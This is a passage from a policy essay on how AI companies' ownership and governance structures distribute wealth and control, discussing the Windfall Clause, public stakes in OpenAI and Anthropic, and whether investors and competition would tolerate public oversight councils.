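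Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, an economic policy researcher, wrote the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* in August 2024. They criticize the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a large fraction of world output. They argue that a company that rich might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. They would rather spread skills, computing power and ownership before wealth becomes concentrated.

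They overstate one part of their case by writing that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate only about 1.81% of those profits. The clause's example rates are 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. The company would therefore donate (0.9 × 0.01) + (9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.81% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. That is ten times what they say, though their argument about timing doesn't depend on this figure.

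The argument about timing also counts against the CI Corporation. Its capped return pays the public only after investors have made their tenfold profit, and Huang and Manning think that kind of redistribution comes too late.

One of the Collective Intelligence Project's suggestions is to encourage AI companies to list on the stock market, so that more people can own a share. Anthropic has now done this, which benefits people with savings to invest. A public fund would reach everyone. In a later essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning propose one modeled on Norway's oil fund, to which AI companies might contribute shares. (Huang had by then joined Anthropic as a researcher.) In July 2026, The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* reported talks about giving the US government a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion,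 a 5% stake would come to about $150 per American. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. These are large gifts, but neither would give citizens a vote on what the companies build.

### Would investors pay, and would rivals win?

*Shared Code* concedes that investors are wary of companies owned by purpose trusts, and that such a trust usually needs a business that already makes money. This is a serious problem for companies building advanced AI. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (The Irish Times, 2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking for patience as it "burns billions of dollars".

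The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a more precise version of the objection. Investors have put enormous sums into both companies while accepting very little control over them, but they were less willing to accept a limit on their profits. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under its profit caps but dropped them when it needed much more, and Anthropic's shares have no cap. This counts against the CI Corporation but is somewhat more favorable to *Shared Code*, which is mostly about control.

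It is only somewhat better, because investors are used to leaving control with founders. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors who trust Anthropic's founders to make them money might feel differently about a randomly selected council that could cancel a product, but no leading AI company has asked investors whether they would accept one.

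The other objection is that a company under public control would fall behind. A council that delayed a model by six months might only drive customers to a less scrupulous competitor. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that competition from Chinese models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their safeguards.

*Shared Code* replies that AI needs public trust to succeed, so an accountable company should have an advantage. But participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots far more than the companies behind them, which suggests that people will use a good product from a company they distrust. A better reply is that most decisions a council might make, such as how a chatbot handles political questions, would cause little delay. For the few that would cause a long delay, such as whether to hold back a powerful model, changing one company's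 ownership is not enough, because its rivals would need to follow the same rule.

If the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had set up ordinary venture-funded companies, progress would probably have been about as fast, since both raised the money they needed and stayed among the leaders with the structures they chose. Safety might have been slightly worse, because Anthropic's directors would have had less freedom to weigh the public interest and OpenAI would have had no foundation with authority over safety. It is unclear how often either arrangement has changed a decision. Participation would have been nearly the same, because both structures moved power from investors to founders, trustees and nonprofit directors rather than to the public. The main exception is the California attorney general's authority over OpenAI, which exists because OpenAI started as a charity.
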